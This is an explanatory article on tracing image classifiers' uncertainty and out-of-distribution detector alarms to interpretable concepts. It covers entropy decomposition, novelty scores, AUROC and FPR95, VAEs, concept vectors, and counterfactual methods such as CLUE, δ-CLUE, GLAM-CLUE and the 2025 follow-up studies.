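# Tracing an image model's uncertainty to interpretable concepts to explain out-of-distribution alarms

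## Uncertainty, out-of-distribution inputs and latent space

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, even when the picture shows something that is not on the list. An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the model's training distribution, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. To catch OOD inputs, engineers pair the classifier with an OOD detector, a rule that scores each input and flags it when the score crosses a threshold.

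*Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a classifier for fifty kinds of animal labels a photograph "Dolphin" and the detector flags the same photograph as OOD. The flag is based on a single number. That number may have crossed the threshold because the animal's skin looks wrong, or because the picture shows open water and no animal, but the user can't tell which from the number alone. Someone deciding whether to discard the photograph or collect more like it needs to know the reason. Several groups of researchers have tried to supply this reason by tracing the number back to named concepts, such as "dolphin-like skin" or heavy rain.

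### Semantic and covariate shift

In semantic shift, the input shows a kind of object outside the model's classes. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. None of the classifier's labels is right, so it should not choose one. Covariate shift changes how a familiar kind of object looks, through rain, blur or a different camera. One of the labels is still right, and a good enough model would choose it. Researchers often produce covariate shift with CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark that applies 19 corruptions, including noise, fog and snow, to small photographs of ten kinds of object, with each corruption at five levels of severity. *TASTE* (2026), a paper on out-of-distribution detection, uses the benchmark in this way.

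Semantic and covariate shift can occur separately or together, and *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as independent axes. A driving system trained only on daytime scenes without bicycles faces semantic shift when a bicycle appears during the day, covariate shift when it encounters familiar objects at night, and both when a bicycle appears at night.

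Researchers disagree on whether a detector should flag covariate shift. Most work aims to detect semantic shift, as Yang and colleagues report, since a model should usually keep working in rain. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these two aims can conflict. They trained a classifier to be uncertain on a collection of outlying images, a common way to improve detection, and its accuracy on covariate-shifted images fell by over 10%. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues for flagging some covariate shift, because some artefacts spoil an image so badly that the task has no sound answer, even though the list of classes has not changed. Both positions are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on the application. But a score alone cannot show whether fog or an unknown animal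 caused a flag, and the two need different remedies, since more foggy training images would help only with the fog.

### Splitting uncertainty with entropy

Predictive uncertainty is how spread out a model's predicted probabilities are. The usual measure is Shannon entropy,

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k ,$$

which is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and, with two classes, 1 bit when each has half.

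A prediction can be spread across several classes because the image is unclear. *Uncertainties of Latent Representations in Computer Vision* (Kirchhof, 2024) compares a clear photograph of a penguin with one that might show a penguin, a seal or a beaver. The second photograph doesn't contain enough information to identify the animal. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity or noise in the data and which further training on more data of the same kind would not remove. Such ambiguity is common. Kirchhof cites a finding that people disagree about the class of 29.9% of the images in ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

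Epistemic uncertainty is the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge, and it appears as disagreement among plausible models. If several networks fit the training data about equally well but give different answers for a new image, the training data did not determine the answer. Measuring epistemic uncertainty therefore takes more than one model. One way to get them is to build an ensemble, training the same network several times from different random starting points. Monte Carlo dropout takes less compute because it runs a single network repeatedly, with a random part of its units switched off each time.

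For $M$ models with predictions $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(M)}$, the standard split, which Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) set out in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, is

$$\underbrace{H\Big(\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_m p^{(m)}\Big)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_m H\big(p^{(m)}\big)}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

The total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The aleatoric part is the average of the models' separate entropies. The difference, $I$, is the mutual information between the label and the choice of model, which measures how much we expect the true label to tell us about which model is right.

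Suppose two models classify an image into two classes, and one predicts (0.9, 0.1) while the other predicts (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each model on its own is fairly sure, with an entropy of $-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.469$ bits. This is the aleatoric part, and the remaining 0.531 bits are epistemic. If both models predict (0.5, 0.5) for a second image, the total is still 1 bit, but each model's own entropy is also 1 bit, so all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. The total alone therefore can't distinguish the two cases.

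The arithmetic is sound, but what it measures is open to dispute. Wimmer and colleagues consider models whose predicted probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the usual way to represent knowing nothing. The epistemic part is then only about 0.28 bits, whereas it is a full bit when half the models are certain of one class and half are certain of the other. One would expect a measure of ignorance to be highest in the first case.

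Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, and much of the field define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data could in principle remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this definition contradicts the mutual-information formula if "more data" means more of the same training data. In the proof, every training example comes from one region, where the labels are coin flips, and the query comes from another, where a hidden bit fixes the label. The formula classifies the whole bit of uncertainty at the query as epistemic. More training examples never reduce this uncertainty, but a single example from the query's own region removes all of it. Many OOD images are in much the same position as that query.

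Young also shows that disagreement within an ensemble depends on the training procedure rather than the epistemic term. If training drives all the members to the same predictor, disagreement falls to zero however much remains unknown. If the networks fit a fixed dataset exactly, disagreement is leftover noise from their random starting weights. So explaining measured epistemic uncertainty means explaining why these particular models disagree, which may not reveal what their training data lacked.

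### Predictive uncertainty and novelty

Entropy describes a classifier's prediction, while a novelty score measures how unusual an image or its representation is, whatever the classifier predicts. Most of the novelty scores relevant here are computed in latent space, the space of a network's internal representations of images. In a classifier, the representation is usually the output of the last hidden layer. For the radar-image classifiers that Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) study in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, this output is a list of 256 numbers, so each image becomes a point in a 256-dimensional space. In *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020) measure the novelty of an image with representation $z$ as its surprise, $-\log p(z)$, where $p$ is a density fitted to the representations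 of the training images.

A two-dimensional toy latent space shows how much novelty and predictive uncertainty can differ. In this example, cats cluster around (−2, 0) and dogs around (2, 0), with a spread of one unit in each direction. Only the first coordinate separates the classes, so the best classifier ignores the second.

- An image at (0, 0) gets a probability of 0.5 for each class, the greatest uncertainty possible, although it lies just two units from either centre.
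- An image at (2, 9) gets a probability above 0.999 of being a dog, and it lies nine units from the nearest centre.

The prediction depends only on the first number, so any correct explanation of the predictive uncertainty must be in terms of that number. The novelty of the image at (2, 9) comes entirely from the second number, which the classifier ignores. Even an accurate explanation of the predictive uncertainty would therefore miss what makes the image novel.

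Choi and colleagues found something similar in real networks. Concepts learned from a classifier alone reproduced the classifier's labels closely, but they reproduced the decisions of its OOD detector much less well.

A model can also classify a novel image correctly. Rainey and colleagues trained their classifiers on simulated radar images with heavy noise added, and applied a novelty score based on the distance to the nearest training image in latent space. Across four trained copies of the network, the score flagged between 48% and 92% of the simulated images without the noise, which the classifiers still labelled accurately. It flagged only 16% to 32% of real radar images taken from similar angles, on which the classifiers were less accurate. Postels and colleagues warn against judging epistemic uncertainty by OOD detection alone, because a model's uncertainty should be low for an unusual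 image that it handles well.

Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that papers have used "epistemic uncertainty" for density-based quantities as well as for ones based on information or variance. Postels and colleagues, for example, identify epistemic uncertainty with how surprising a representation is, which is a novelty score in the sense used above.

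### Detector scores and how researchers grade them

An OOD detector can put its threshold on either kind of quantity. Three scores come up again and again:

- Maximum softmax probability (MSP), the original baseline, is the largest of the predicted class probabilities, and a low value suggests an OOD input.
- The energy score is $-\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$, where the $f_k(x)$ are the logits, the raw class scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities, and a low energy suggests an ID input.
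- The Mahalanobis distance is the distance in latent space from an image's representation to the nearest class centre, scaled by how widely the training data spread in each direction.

MSP measures predictive uncertainty, the Mahalanobis distance measures novelty, and energy falls somewhere between them. Unlike MSP, energy also depends on the overall size of the logits. For example, logits of (10, 0) and (2, −8) give identical probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, but their energies are about −10 and −2.

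Researchers mostly report two figures to compare detectors. The first, AUROC, is the chance that a detector gives a random ID input a higher familiarity score than a random OOD input. Suppose four ID images score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and three OOD images score 0.85, 0.50 and 0.30. The ID image scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs; in the other two, ID images scoring 0.80 and 0.60 are paired with the OOD image scoring 0.85. The AUROC is therefore 10/12, or 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

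FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID when it accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. With 20 ID images, the threshold lets 19 pass. If 4 of 10 OOD images also pass, FPR95 is 40%. FPR95 and AUROC can diverge because a few odd ID images may force the threshold down while hardly changing the number of ID-OOD pairs ranked correctly.

Common detectors do worse on these measures than their wide use suggests. Li and colleagues tested 14 models with ImageNet-1k as the ID data. Scores computed from the logits, such as MSP and energy, had an average FPR95 of over 60%, so most OOD images passed as ID. The same scores had an AUROC of only around 0.6 for telling OOD images from ID photographs that contain objects of several classes, which naturally have uncertain labels.

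Distance in latent space can also fail to detect out-of-distribution inputs. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so its representations of the two overlapped. Postels and colleagues discuss this problem as feature collapse. It limits explanation as well as detection, because differences missing from the latent space cannot appear in explanations built from it.

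Estimating epistemic uncertainty does not easily solve the problem of detecting OOD inputs. Li and colleagues fitted a range of plausible final layers to a fixed network, and OOD detection got worse as they added ID training data, because the plausible layers converged. They conclude that detecting OOD inputs with a classifier trained only on ID data is misconceived. Even if that conclusion is too strong, explaining a mistaken alarm cannot make it correct. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the model's output, so a perfectly faithful explanation of a mistaken alarm will give the reason for the mistake.

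### Variational autoencoders and disentanglement

A classifier's latent space has no built-in route back to pictures, which makes it hard to see what a movement in that space means. A variational autoencoder (VAE), a design that Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in 2013, has such a route. Its encoder turns an image $x$ into a distribution $q(z \mid x)$ over latent variables, usually a bell curve with mean $\mu_j$ and variance $\sigma_j^2$ for each latent dimension $j$. Its decoder turns a sample from that distribution back into an image. Training maximises

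$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

with $\beta = 1$ in the ordinary VAE. The expectation rewards accurate reconstruction. The KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another, pulls the encoding towards a fixed prior $p(z)$, normally a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension.

With these choices, the KL term is a sum over dimensions of $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \ln \sigma_j^2 - 1)$. A dimension with mean 0 and variance 1 adds nothing to the sum, and if it has those values for every image, it carries no information. A dimension with mean 2 and variance 0.01 adds about 3.8. Comparing these terms for a given image identifies the dimension that departs most from the prior.

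In 2017, Irina Higgins and colleagues at DeepMind proposed the beta-VAE, which raises the weight $\beta$ above 1. This increases the penalty for storing information in the latent variables. In practice, it often leads the network to represent separate properties in separate dimensions, but reconstructions are usually blurrier.

A generative factor is a property that varies across images, such as rain intensity or the stroke width of a handwritten digit. Disentanglement means that each factor has its own latent dimension or dimensions, so that increasing one dimension adds rain without changing the street. The training objective encourages disentanglement but does not guarantee it, and unlabelled images alone are not enough to identify a single correct arrangement.

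Uncertainty attribution divides a model's uncertainty about one input among pixels, latent factors or concepts. Disentanglement makes the shares assigned to latent dimensions easier to interpret. If a dimension encodes only rain, a large share can be labelled "rain". A share assigned to a dimension that mixes rain and brightness may be just as accurate, but no single word describes it.

### Concept vectors and heat maps

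Researchers can use concept vectors to attach names to directions in an existing classifier's representation without training a separate image model. A concept vector is a direction that they take to stand for a human-readable property. Choi and colleagues write $\phi(x)$ for the representation of image $x$ and $c$ for a concept vector of length 1. The concept score is the inner product $\langle \phi(x), c \rangle$, which measures how strongly the representation points along the concept vector. For a representation of (3, 4), a concept vector of (0.6, 0.8) gives a score of 5, and a concept vector of (0.8, −0.6) gives 0.

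Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on the common assumption that readable properties correspond to straight directions in the representation. When an algorithm finds the directions by itself, a person usually names them by looking at the images or image patches with the highest scores. An explanation can therefore fail because the direction did not affect the model's output, or because it did but the person misnamed it. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a representation as a few active features from a large dictionary, also produce features that a person has to name in this way.

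Uncertainty attribution more commonly uses a heat map, which colours an image's pixels by how much they contribute. Roberts, Schulz and colleagues (2025) object in *Conceptualizing Uncertainty* that a heat map shows which part of the image mattered but not why. In their example, a classifier of dog breeds labels a photograph of a white wolf as a Samoyed, a white sled dog. Their method links the label to concepts of a Samoyed's ears, face and legs, and the uncertainty to concepts of a wolf's head, fur and legs. Heat maps for the label and the uncertainty would overlap on the head and legs, so they would show little more than that the animal mattered, whereas the concepts distinguish its resemblance to a Samoyed from its resemblance to a wolf. Blur across a whole photograph is even harder to explain with a heat map because it has no single location, but "motion blur" can be a concept.

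## CLUE: changing an image until the model is sure

One way to explain a classifier's uncertainty about an image is to find a similar image on which the classifier is certain and look at what changed. The second image is a counterfactual, because it shows how the input would have to differ for the output to differ. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues applied this idea to predictive uncertainty in *Getting a CLUE* (2020), which introduced Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE). The only earlier method they knew of for interpreting uncertainty estimates was uncertainty sensitivity analysis, which Stefan Depeweg and colleagues proposed in 2017. That method works directly on pixels and fails on images, which is why CLUE works in latent space.

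### Why pixel gradients produce noise

Uncertainty sensitivity analysis uses the gradient of the uncertainty, which gives the rate at which the entropy $H$ changes as each pixel gets brighter. The importance of pixel $i$ is the average size of that rate over $N$ test images:

$$I_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial H(x_n)}{\partial x_{n,i}}\right| .$$

To explain a single image $x_0$, one can take a step against the gradient of the entropy $H$, giving $x_0 - \eta\nabla H(x_0)$, where $\eta$ sets the step size. This changes each pixel in the direction that lowers the entropy.

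Antorán and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Their classifier was a Bayesian neural network, which averaged the predictions of 300 plausible sets of weights. The step turned a digit the network was uncertain about into a speckled version of it, for which the network's prediction had low entropy. Some of the speckle fell on pixels that are black throughout MNIST. The importance map for the whole test set looked like white noise.

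An image has so many pixels that small changes to each can add up to a large change in the model's prediction. Suppose half of the 784 pixels can move in the direction that favours a 7 over a 9, and moving one of them across its full brightness range would shift the log-odds by only 0.2. Moving all 392 by 5% of the range shifts the log-odds by 392 × 0.05 × 0.2, or about 3.9, which raises the probability of a 7 from 0.55 to 0.98. No single change is visible as a feature of the digit. The result is an adversarial example, an input with small alterations that exploit a weakness of the network.

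On real MNIST digits, the noise from the gradient step lowered the network's entropy almost as much as CLUE did, by an average of 0.60 compared with 0.63. But the images from the gradient step lay much further from the nearest training image, at a distance of 6.9 compared with 4.4 for CLUE. A fall in entropy therefore doesn't show that an explanation contains anything a person would recognise as the reason for the uncertainty.

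### The search through latent space

CLUE changes the latent code of a VAE instead of the pixels. The VAE for MNIST has 20 latent dimensions, so the search adjusts 20 numbers, and the decoder turns each setting into something that usually resembles a digit. Writing $\mu_\theta(z)$ for the decoded image, the search minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = H\big(y \mid \mu_\theta(z)\big) + \lambda_x \lVert \mu_\theta(z) - x_0 \rVert_1 .$$

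The first term is the classifier's uncertainty about the decoded image. The second is the sum of the absolute pixel differences from the original, multiplied by a weight $\lambda_x$, which is about 0.03 for MNIST. The full objective also has an optional term that penalises changes to the prediction, but Antorán and colleagues switched it off in their main experiments.

The algorithm has five steps:

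1. Encode the original image and use the mean of the encoding as the starting code.
2. Decode the current code into an image.
3. Run the classifier on that image and compute its uncertainty.
4. Add the distance from the original, and adjust the code by gradient descent to reduce the total.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the improvement has been below 1% of the starting total for three rounds in a row, or until 35 rounds have passed.

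The classifier and the VAE stay fixed during the search. The gradient passes back through the classifier and then the decoder, so the method needs access to both networks and a differentiable uncertainty measure. Some latent codes, especially those in the gaps between clusters of digits, decode to malformed shapes. The classifier tends to be uncertain about these too, so the first term of the objective pushes the search away from them.

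In an invented example of this trade-off, a handwritten 7 has a hook at the top left that almost closes into a loop. The classifier gives it probabilities of 0.5 for a 7, 0.4 for a 9 and 0.1 for a 4, which gives an entropy of 0.94 with natural logarithms. The VAE's first reconstruction has the same entropy and differs from the original by a total of 8 units of brightness, so the starting loss is 0.94 + 0.03 × 8 = 1.18.

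As the code moves, the hook fades. At a distance of 20 units, the probabilities are 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.15 and the loss is 0.75. Straightening the whole stem as well would lower the entropy to 0.05, but it would raise the distance to 30 units and the loss to 0.95. The search therefore settles near the image without the hook and doesn't straighten the stem.

To display the result, Antorán and colleagues subtract the original from the counterfactual and square each difference while keeping its sign. A pixel in the hook that falls from 0.9 to 0 gets −0.81, while a stray reconstruction error of 0.1 shrinks to 0.01. One colour marks ink to remove and another marks ink to add, so when a missing stroke makes a digit ambiguous, CLUE can draw it. Popular feature-importance methods such as LIME and SHAP can't show what to add because they divide credit among the features already present.

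### A second generative model as the source of the data

The search minimises the classifier's entropy, so measuring that entropy afterwards is a weak test of whether a counterfactual removes real ambiguity or only exploits the classifier. To find out, Antorán and colleagues needed the true probability of each label. These probabilities are unknown for real data, so they built an artificial data source.

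The researchers trained a separate generative model on images and labels together and treated it as the ground truth. They used samples from this model to train a new classifier and a new VAE. They then used further samples as test images and generated counterfactuals for the uncertain ones. The ground-truth model could give the correct label probabilities for any original or counterfactual image. If the entropy of these probabilities was lower for the counterfactual than for the original, the change had resolved an ambiguity in the data. Noise that exploits the classifier's weaknesses should have little effect on the ground-truth model.

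This works directly only for aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is a property of the classifier and has no true value in the data source. As a proxy, the researchers used the drop in the classifier's error, measured against the ground-truth model's labels.

They compared CLUE with the single gradient step and with U-FIDO, their adaptation of an existing method that masks parts of an input and fills them in with a generative model. They scored each method from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), combining the uncertainty explained with the size of the change. For aleatoric uncertainty on MNIST, CLUE scored 0.27, U-FIDO 0.50 and the gradient step 0.68. For epistemic uncertainty, the scores were 0.26, 0.38 and 0.66, in the same order.

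CLUE did not lead on every kind of data. The researchers also tested the methods on four tables of records, such as credit histories and wine measurements, with 4 to 23 input variables. Across all ten combinations of dataset and type of uncertainty, CLUE and U-FIDO each had the best score outright in four, and CLUE's four included both for MNIST. Searching in latent space had an advantage mainly when there were many input variables.

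The test is built on a VAE-type model, which may favour CLUE because CLUE also uses a VAE. Antorán and colleagues reply that U-FIDO uses a generative model too and would gain equally. This answers the concern for U-FIDO but not for the gradient step, which uses no generative model. Their results on real data agree with the test's, which reduces the concern. A larger gap is the lack of OOD inputs. Every image they explained came from the same source as the training images, so the test shows only that CLUE can resolve ambiguity within a distribution.

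### Two user studies

Antorán and colleagues also tested whether CLUE helps people predict when a model will be uncertain. Participants saw one record on which the model was uncertain and a contrasting record on which it was certain, then predicted whether the model would be certain about a third. The records came from a law-school dataset and from COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending.

Four groups of ten machine-learning graduate students answered 18 questions each. The groups differed only in the source of the record the model was certain about: CLUE, a similar real record chosen by a person, a real record chosen at random, or a gradient step.

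| Source of the certain record | All questions | Model was certain | Model was uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 82% | 71% | 96% |
| Chosen by a person | 62% | 38% | 93% |
| Random | 62% | 31% | 100% |
| Gradient step | 53% | 21% | 93% |

Almost all of the difference comes from questions where the model was certain. The other three groups did worse than chance on these, which suggests that they answered "uncertain" by default. Participants who saw CLUE's examples could more often tell when the model was certain about a record. Those shown the gradient step did worse than those shown a random record, so a misleading explanation may be worse than an irrelevant one.

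A smaller study used images and is closer to the OOD problem, because the researchers created the cause of the uncertainty themselves. They kept only the fours, sevens and nines in MNIST, then deleted 520 sevens from the training set (40 with a dash across the stem, plus the 12 sevens most similar to each). They did the same for fours with a closed, triangular top. The test set still contained both styles, and the classifier trained on the remaining digits had high epistemic uncertainty about them.

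Five students saw example digits labelled "certain" or "uncertain" and predicted the label of new digits with 67% accuracy. Five others, who also saw a CLUE for each uncertain example, reached 88%. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since the study had only ten participants and ten questions. The students also predicted only whether the model would be uncertain, not why, so the study doesn't measure how often people identify the right reason.

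### Many valid answers for one image

There are often several ways to change an uncertain digit so that the model becomes certain. Removing the hook from the ambiguous 7 could make it a clear 7, while closing the hook could make it a 9. Gradient descent finds only one solution per run, depending on where it starts, and a user who sees only that one may think it is the only explanation. Antorán and colleagues ran the search several times, adding a little random noise to the starting code each time. This produced counterfactuals of different classes, but a few runs barely lowered the uncertainty.

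*δ-CLUE* (Ley, Bhatt and Weller, 2021) makes the repeated search more systematic by starting from many points inside a ball of radius $\delta$ around the original latent code. Whenever a step would leave the ball, the algorithm moves the code back to the surface. On the eight most uncertain MNIST test digits, larger balls gave counterfactuals with lower uncertainty that were also less like the original. From one digit, the search produced both a 7 and a 9 that the model classified with confidence. A user can summarize what the image could be by counting the classes among 100 such solutions and noting how far each lies from the original.

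In small balls, nearly all the solutions lie on the surface, which means that the boundary stopped the search while it was still lowering its objective. The user's choice of radius $\delta$ then partly determines the explanation. Many of the 100 solutions are also near-copies of one another.

∇-CLUE deals with the copies by searching for several counterfactuals at once and rewarding differences among them. Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2021), in *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates*, minimise

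$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathcal{L}(z_i) \;-\; \lambda_D\, D(z_1,\dots,z_k),$$

where $D$ measures diversity. Their main choice for $D$ is the determinant of a matrix whose entries are $1/(1+d_{ij})$, with $d_{ij}$ the distance between two codes. For two codes at distance $d$, this equals $1 - 1/(1+d)^2$. It is 0 when they coincide and 0.75 when they are one unit apart. With sets of ten counterfactuals, a larger $\lambda_D$ raised diversity on almost every other measure too, at the cost of slightly higher uncertainty. ∇-CLUE also needed fewer counterfactuals than δ-CLUE to reach the same diversity.

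GLAM-CLUE, from the same paper, replaces CLUE's slow search for each image with a single shift in latent space. It learns this shift for a whole group of images, for example from uncertain fours to certain fours, and adds it to the code of every new image in the group. Ley and colleagues measured 0.024 seconds per MNIST digit, about 200 times faster than CLUE's 4.68 seconds. Learning the shift took 17.6 seconds, about as long as four CLUE searches. The classifier still labelled 98% of the shifted fours as fours, compared with 87% for CLUE, which is not constrained to keep the class.

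A shared shift helps describe what makes fours difficult in general. It is less suited to explaining a single alarm, because it applies the same latent change to a four with a closed top as to one with a missing stroke. The shift also has to be meaningful for the whole group. In early trials with Synbols, a dataset of computer-drawn characters, Ley and colleagues found that baselines using the difference between group averages produced almost incoherent images. They suspect that characters on white and black backgrounds cancelled each other out, and suggest splitting such groups into clusters first.

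### From a counterfactual to a heat map

The difference between an image and its counterfactual shows which pixels changed, but a pixel whose brightness changed a lot may have contributed little to the uncertainty. In *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021) use the counterfactual as the starting point for attributing the uncertainty, giving each pixel a share of the entropy.

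Their method first searches the latent space for the code of an image that is similar to the original and that the classifier puts in the same class with almost no uncertainty. A separate search finds the code that best reconstructs the original. The method then moves in a straight line from the first code to the second, decoding an image at each small step. For each pixel, it adds up how much the pixel's changes raised or lowered the entropy along the path. This path integral can also assign contributions to latent factors instead of pixels. Since the entropy at the start is close to zero, the contributions add up to roughly the whole entropy of the original image, a property called completeness.

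The path ends at a reconstruction, which never matches the original exactly. Perez and colleagues therefore add a short segment through pixel space, from the reconstruction to the real image, so that the total also includes the reconstruction error.

To compare methods, they blurred the pixels that each method rated as contributing most to the uncertainty and recorded the largest fall in entropy. On MNIST, blurring away 5% of the image's information content removed 87% of the uncertainty when they used their own method to choose the pixels, compared with 29% when they used CLUE's pixel differences. For a classifier that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities, the figures were 32% and 3%. The test is somewhat unfair to CLUE, because blurring can't draw a missing stroke, so finding one doesn't improve a method's score.

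In the same experiments, a straight path through pixel space from the same kind of counterfactual also removed 87% on MNIST, so a good counterfactual was enough for digits. On the smile classifier, the straight path removed only 18%, probably because averaging two faces pixel by pixel gives unnatural images, whereas the latent path passes through plausible faces.

Requiring the same class also narrows the explanation. For the ambiguous 7, the method can show what stops the digit from being a clear 7, but not what stops it from being a clear 9. If the true class is not on the classifier's list, the heat map shows what stops the image from being a clear example of the wrong class.

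### What CLUE returns for an out-of-distribution image

Antorán and colleagues describe the result for an OOD input as its nearest in-distribution analogue. For the photograph of a white wolf that a dog classifier labels a Samoyed, an ideal CLUE would be a similar picture of an actual Samoyed. The map of differences would cover parts of the head, fur and legs. A person who knows what wolves look like could then work out that the animal is a wolf, but they would have to supply that concept themselves because CLUE's output contains no words.

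The comparison also works only when the classifier is uncertain. The novel image at (2, 9) in the toy latent space of cats and dogs has an entropy of almost zero, so the search would have almost no uncertainty to remove. For MNIST, Antorán and colleagues generate CLUEs only for images with an entropy above 0.5. Explaining an alarm from a novelty score would require replacing the entropy in the objective with that score.

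The autoencoder can also remove whatever is strange about an image before the search begins, because a VAE learns to reproduce the kinds of image in its training set and may fail to reproduce unfamiliar features. Antorán and colleagues saw this with low-capacity VAEs on ordinary MNIST digits, where encoding and decoding alone removed much of the classifier's uncertainty. The resulting maps highlighted what the VAE could not reproduce, which need not be what made the classifier uncertain. Ley and colleagues likewise found that VAEs with fewer latent dimensions gave blurrier and more certain counterfactuals.

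A simple check is to measure the entropy of the VAE's reconstruction as well as that of the original image and the CLUE. If the entropy is 0.94 for the original, 0.30 for the reconstruction and 0.15 for the CLUE, the search accounts for only 0.15 of the total fall of 0.79, and the reconstruction accounts for the other 0.64. A user who sees only the original and the CLUE can't tell this apart from a successful search.

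Antorán and colleagues recommend a more powerful VAE and suggest training it on extra unlabelled data. This should help with unusual images that are still in-distribution, but OOD images place conflicting demands on the VAE. It has to reproduce the unfamiliar feature well enough for the search to start from an accurate copy, but CLUE also relies on the VAE to keep its answers within the familiar distribution. If the extra data include the unfamiliar feature, the VAE may no longer treat it as unfamiliar, and if they don't, the VAE may still erase it.

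### Successors and tests from 2025

Some later work avoids the autoencoder. Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose keeping counterfactuals realistic by using the model's own epistemic uncertainty, which should be high wherever training data are sparse. They test this on tabular data. The speckled digits suggest it may not work for images. They looked nothing like the training data, but the classifier gave them low total entropy, so the epistemic part, which can't exceed the total, was also low.

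Ordinary counterfactuals, which change the predicted class, may also be more dependable for some kinds of uncertainty than others. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) reports that they were more stable for inputs with higher aleatoric uncertainty, across ten datasets and for almost all the measures used. This result fits the ambiguous 7, which lies between two known classes, but is less reassuring for an image that lies far from all of them.

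Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, use counterfactuals to detect OOD inputs. For each class other than the predicted one, they find a counterfactual in the classifier's latent space and measure how far away it is. They average these distances and divide the average by the distance from the image to the training mean. A small result suggests an OOD input, because such inputs tend to lie closer to the boundaries between classes.

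With CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, as the ID data, the better of two versions had an AUROC of 0.97 and an FPR95 of 14%. The best figures among eight existing detectors were 0.83 and 50%. On CIFAR-10, it only roughly matched the best of them. The same counterfactuals determine the score and serve as the explanation, so the explanation is tied more closely to the alarm than in CLUE. However, each counterfactual shows what would turn the image into a different known class, which falls short of showing what is unfamiliar about the image.

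*Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals* (Pohland and Tomlin, 2025) is the most direct test of whether counterfactual images reveal a known cause. Pohland and Tomlin call it the first work to explain low confidence with counterfactual images, although CLUE had already done so for digits. Their competency score multiplies the largest class probability by the estimated probability that the image is in-distribution, which they derive from an autoencoder's reconstruction error. The score therefore covers both uncertainty and novelty.

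They used two classifiers, one for terrain in a simulated lunar landscape and one for German speed-limit signs. For each classifier, they collected 600 low-competency images, 100 for each of six known causes. Five of the causes were altered brightness, altered contrast, altered saturation, added noise and pixelation. The sixth was unfamiliar content, such as astronauts or buildings in the lunar images and a 20 km/h speed-limit sign that was missing from the training data.

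Gradient descent on pixels again gave poor explanations. It raised competency above the threshold for 98% of the speed-sign images but barely changed how they looked, and the results scored worse than the damaged originals on a standard measure of realism. Gradient descent in the autoencoder's latent space, which closely resembles CLUE, succeeded for 98% of the lunar images and all of the speed-sign images. The counterfactuals often corrected the actual fault, for example by removing astronauts, clearing noise, or replacing the 2 on the unfamiliar sign with a familiar digit.

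Pohland and Tomlin then asked the 11-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3.2, a language model that accepts images, to name the difference. They checked by hand whether each answer gave the true cause. The table compares answers based on the original image alone with answers based on the original and a counterfactual from the latent search.

| True cause | Lunar, original only | Lunar, with counterfactual | Signs, original only | Signs, with counterfactual |
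|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar content | 8% | 25% | 2% | 0% |
| Brightness | 1% | 10% | 4% | 21% |
| Contrast | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |
| Saturation | 1% | 14% | 0% | 12% |
| Noise | 6% | 73% | 10% | 64% |
| Pixelation | 91% | 85% | 98% | 81% |
| Average | 19% | 36% | 19% | 30% |

Without a counterfactual, the language model did little better than the 17% it would have scored by answering "pixelation" every time. Most of the improvement with a counterfactual came from noise. The counterfactual didn't help at all for the unfamiliar speed limit, the one clear case of a new class, even though the digit that mattered had changed. LLaMA 3.2 is small by current standards, and a stronger model might notice the digit. People might notice it too, but Pohland and Tomlin did not test them.

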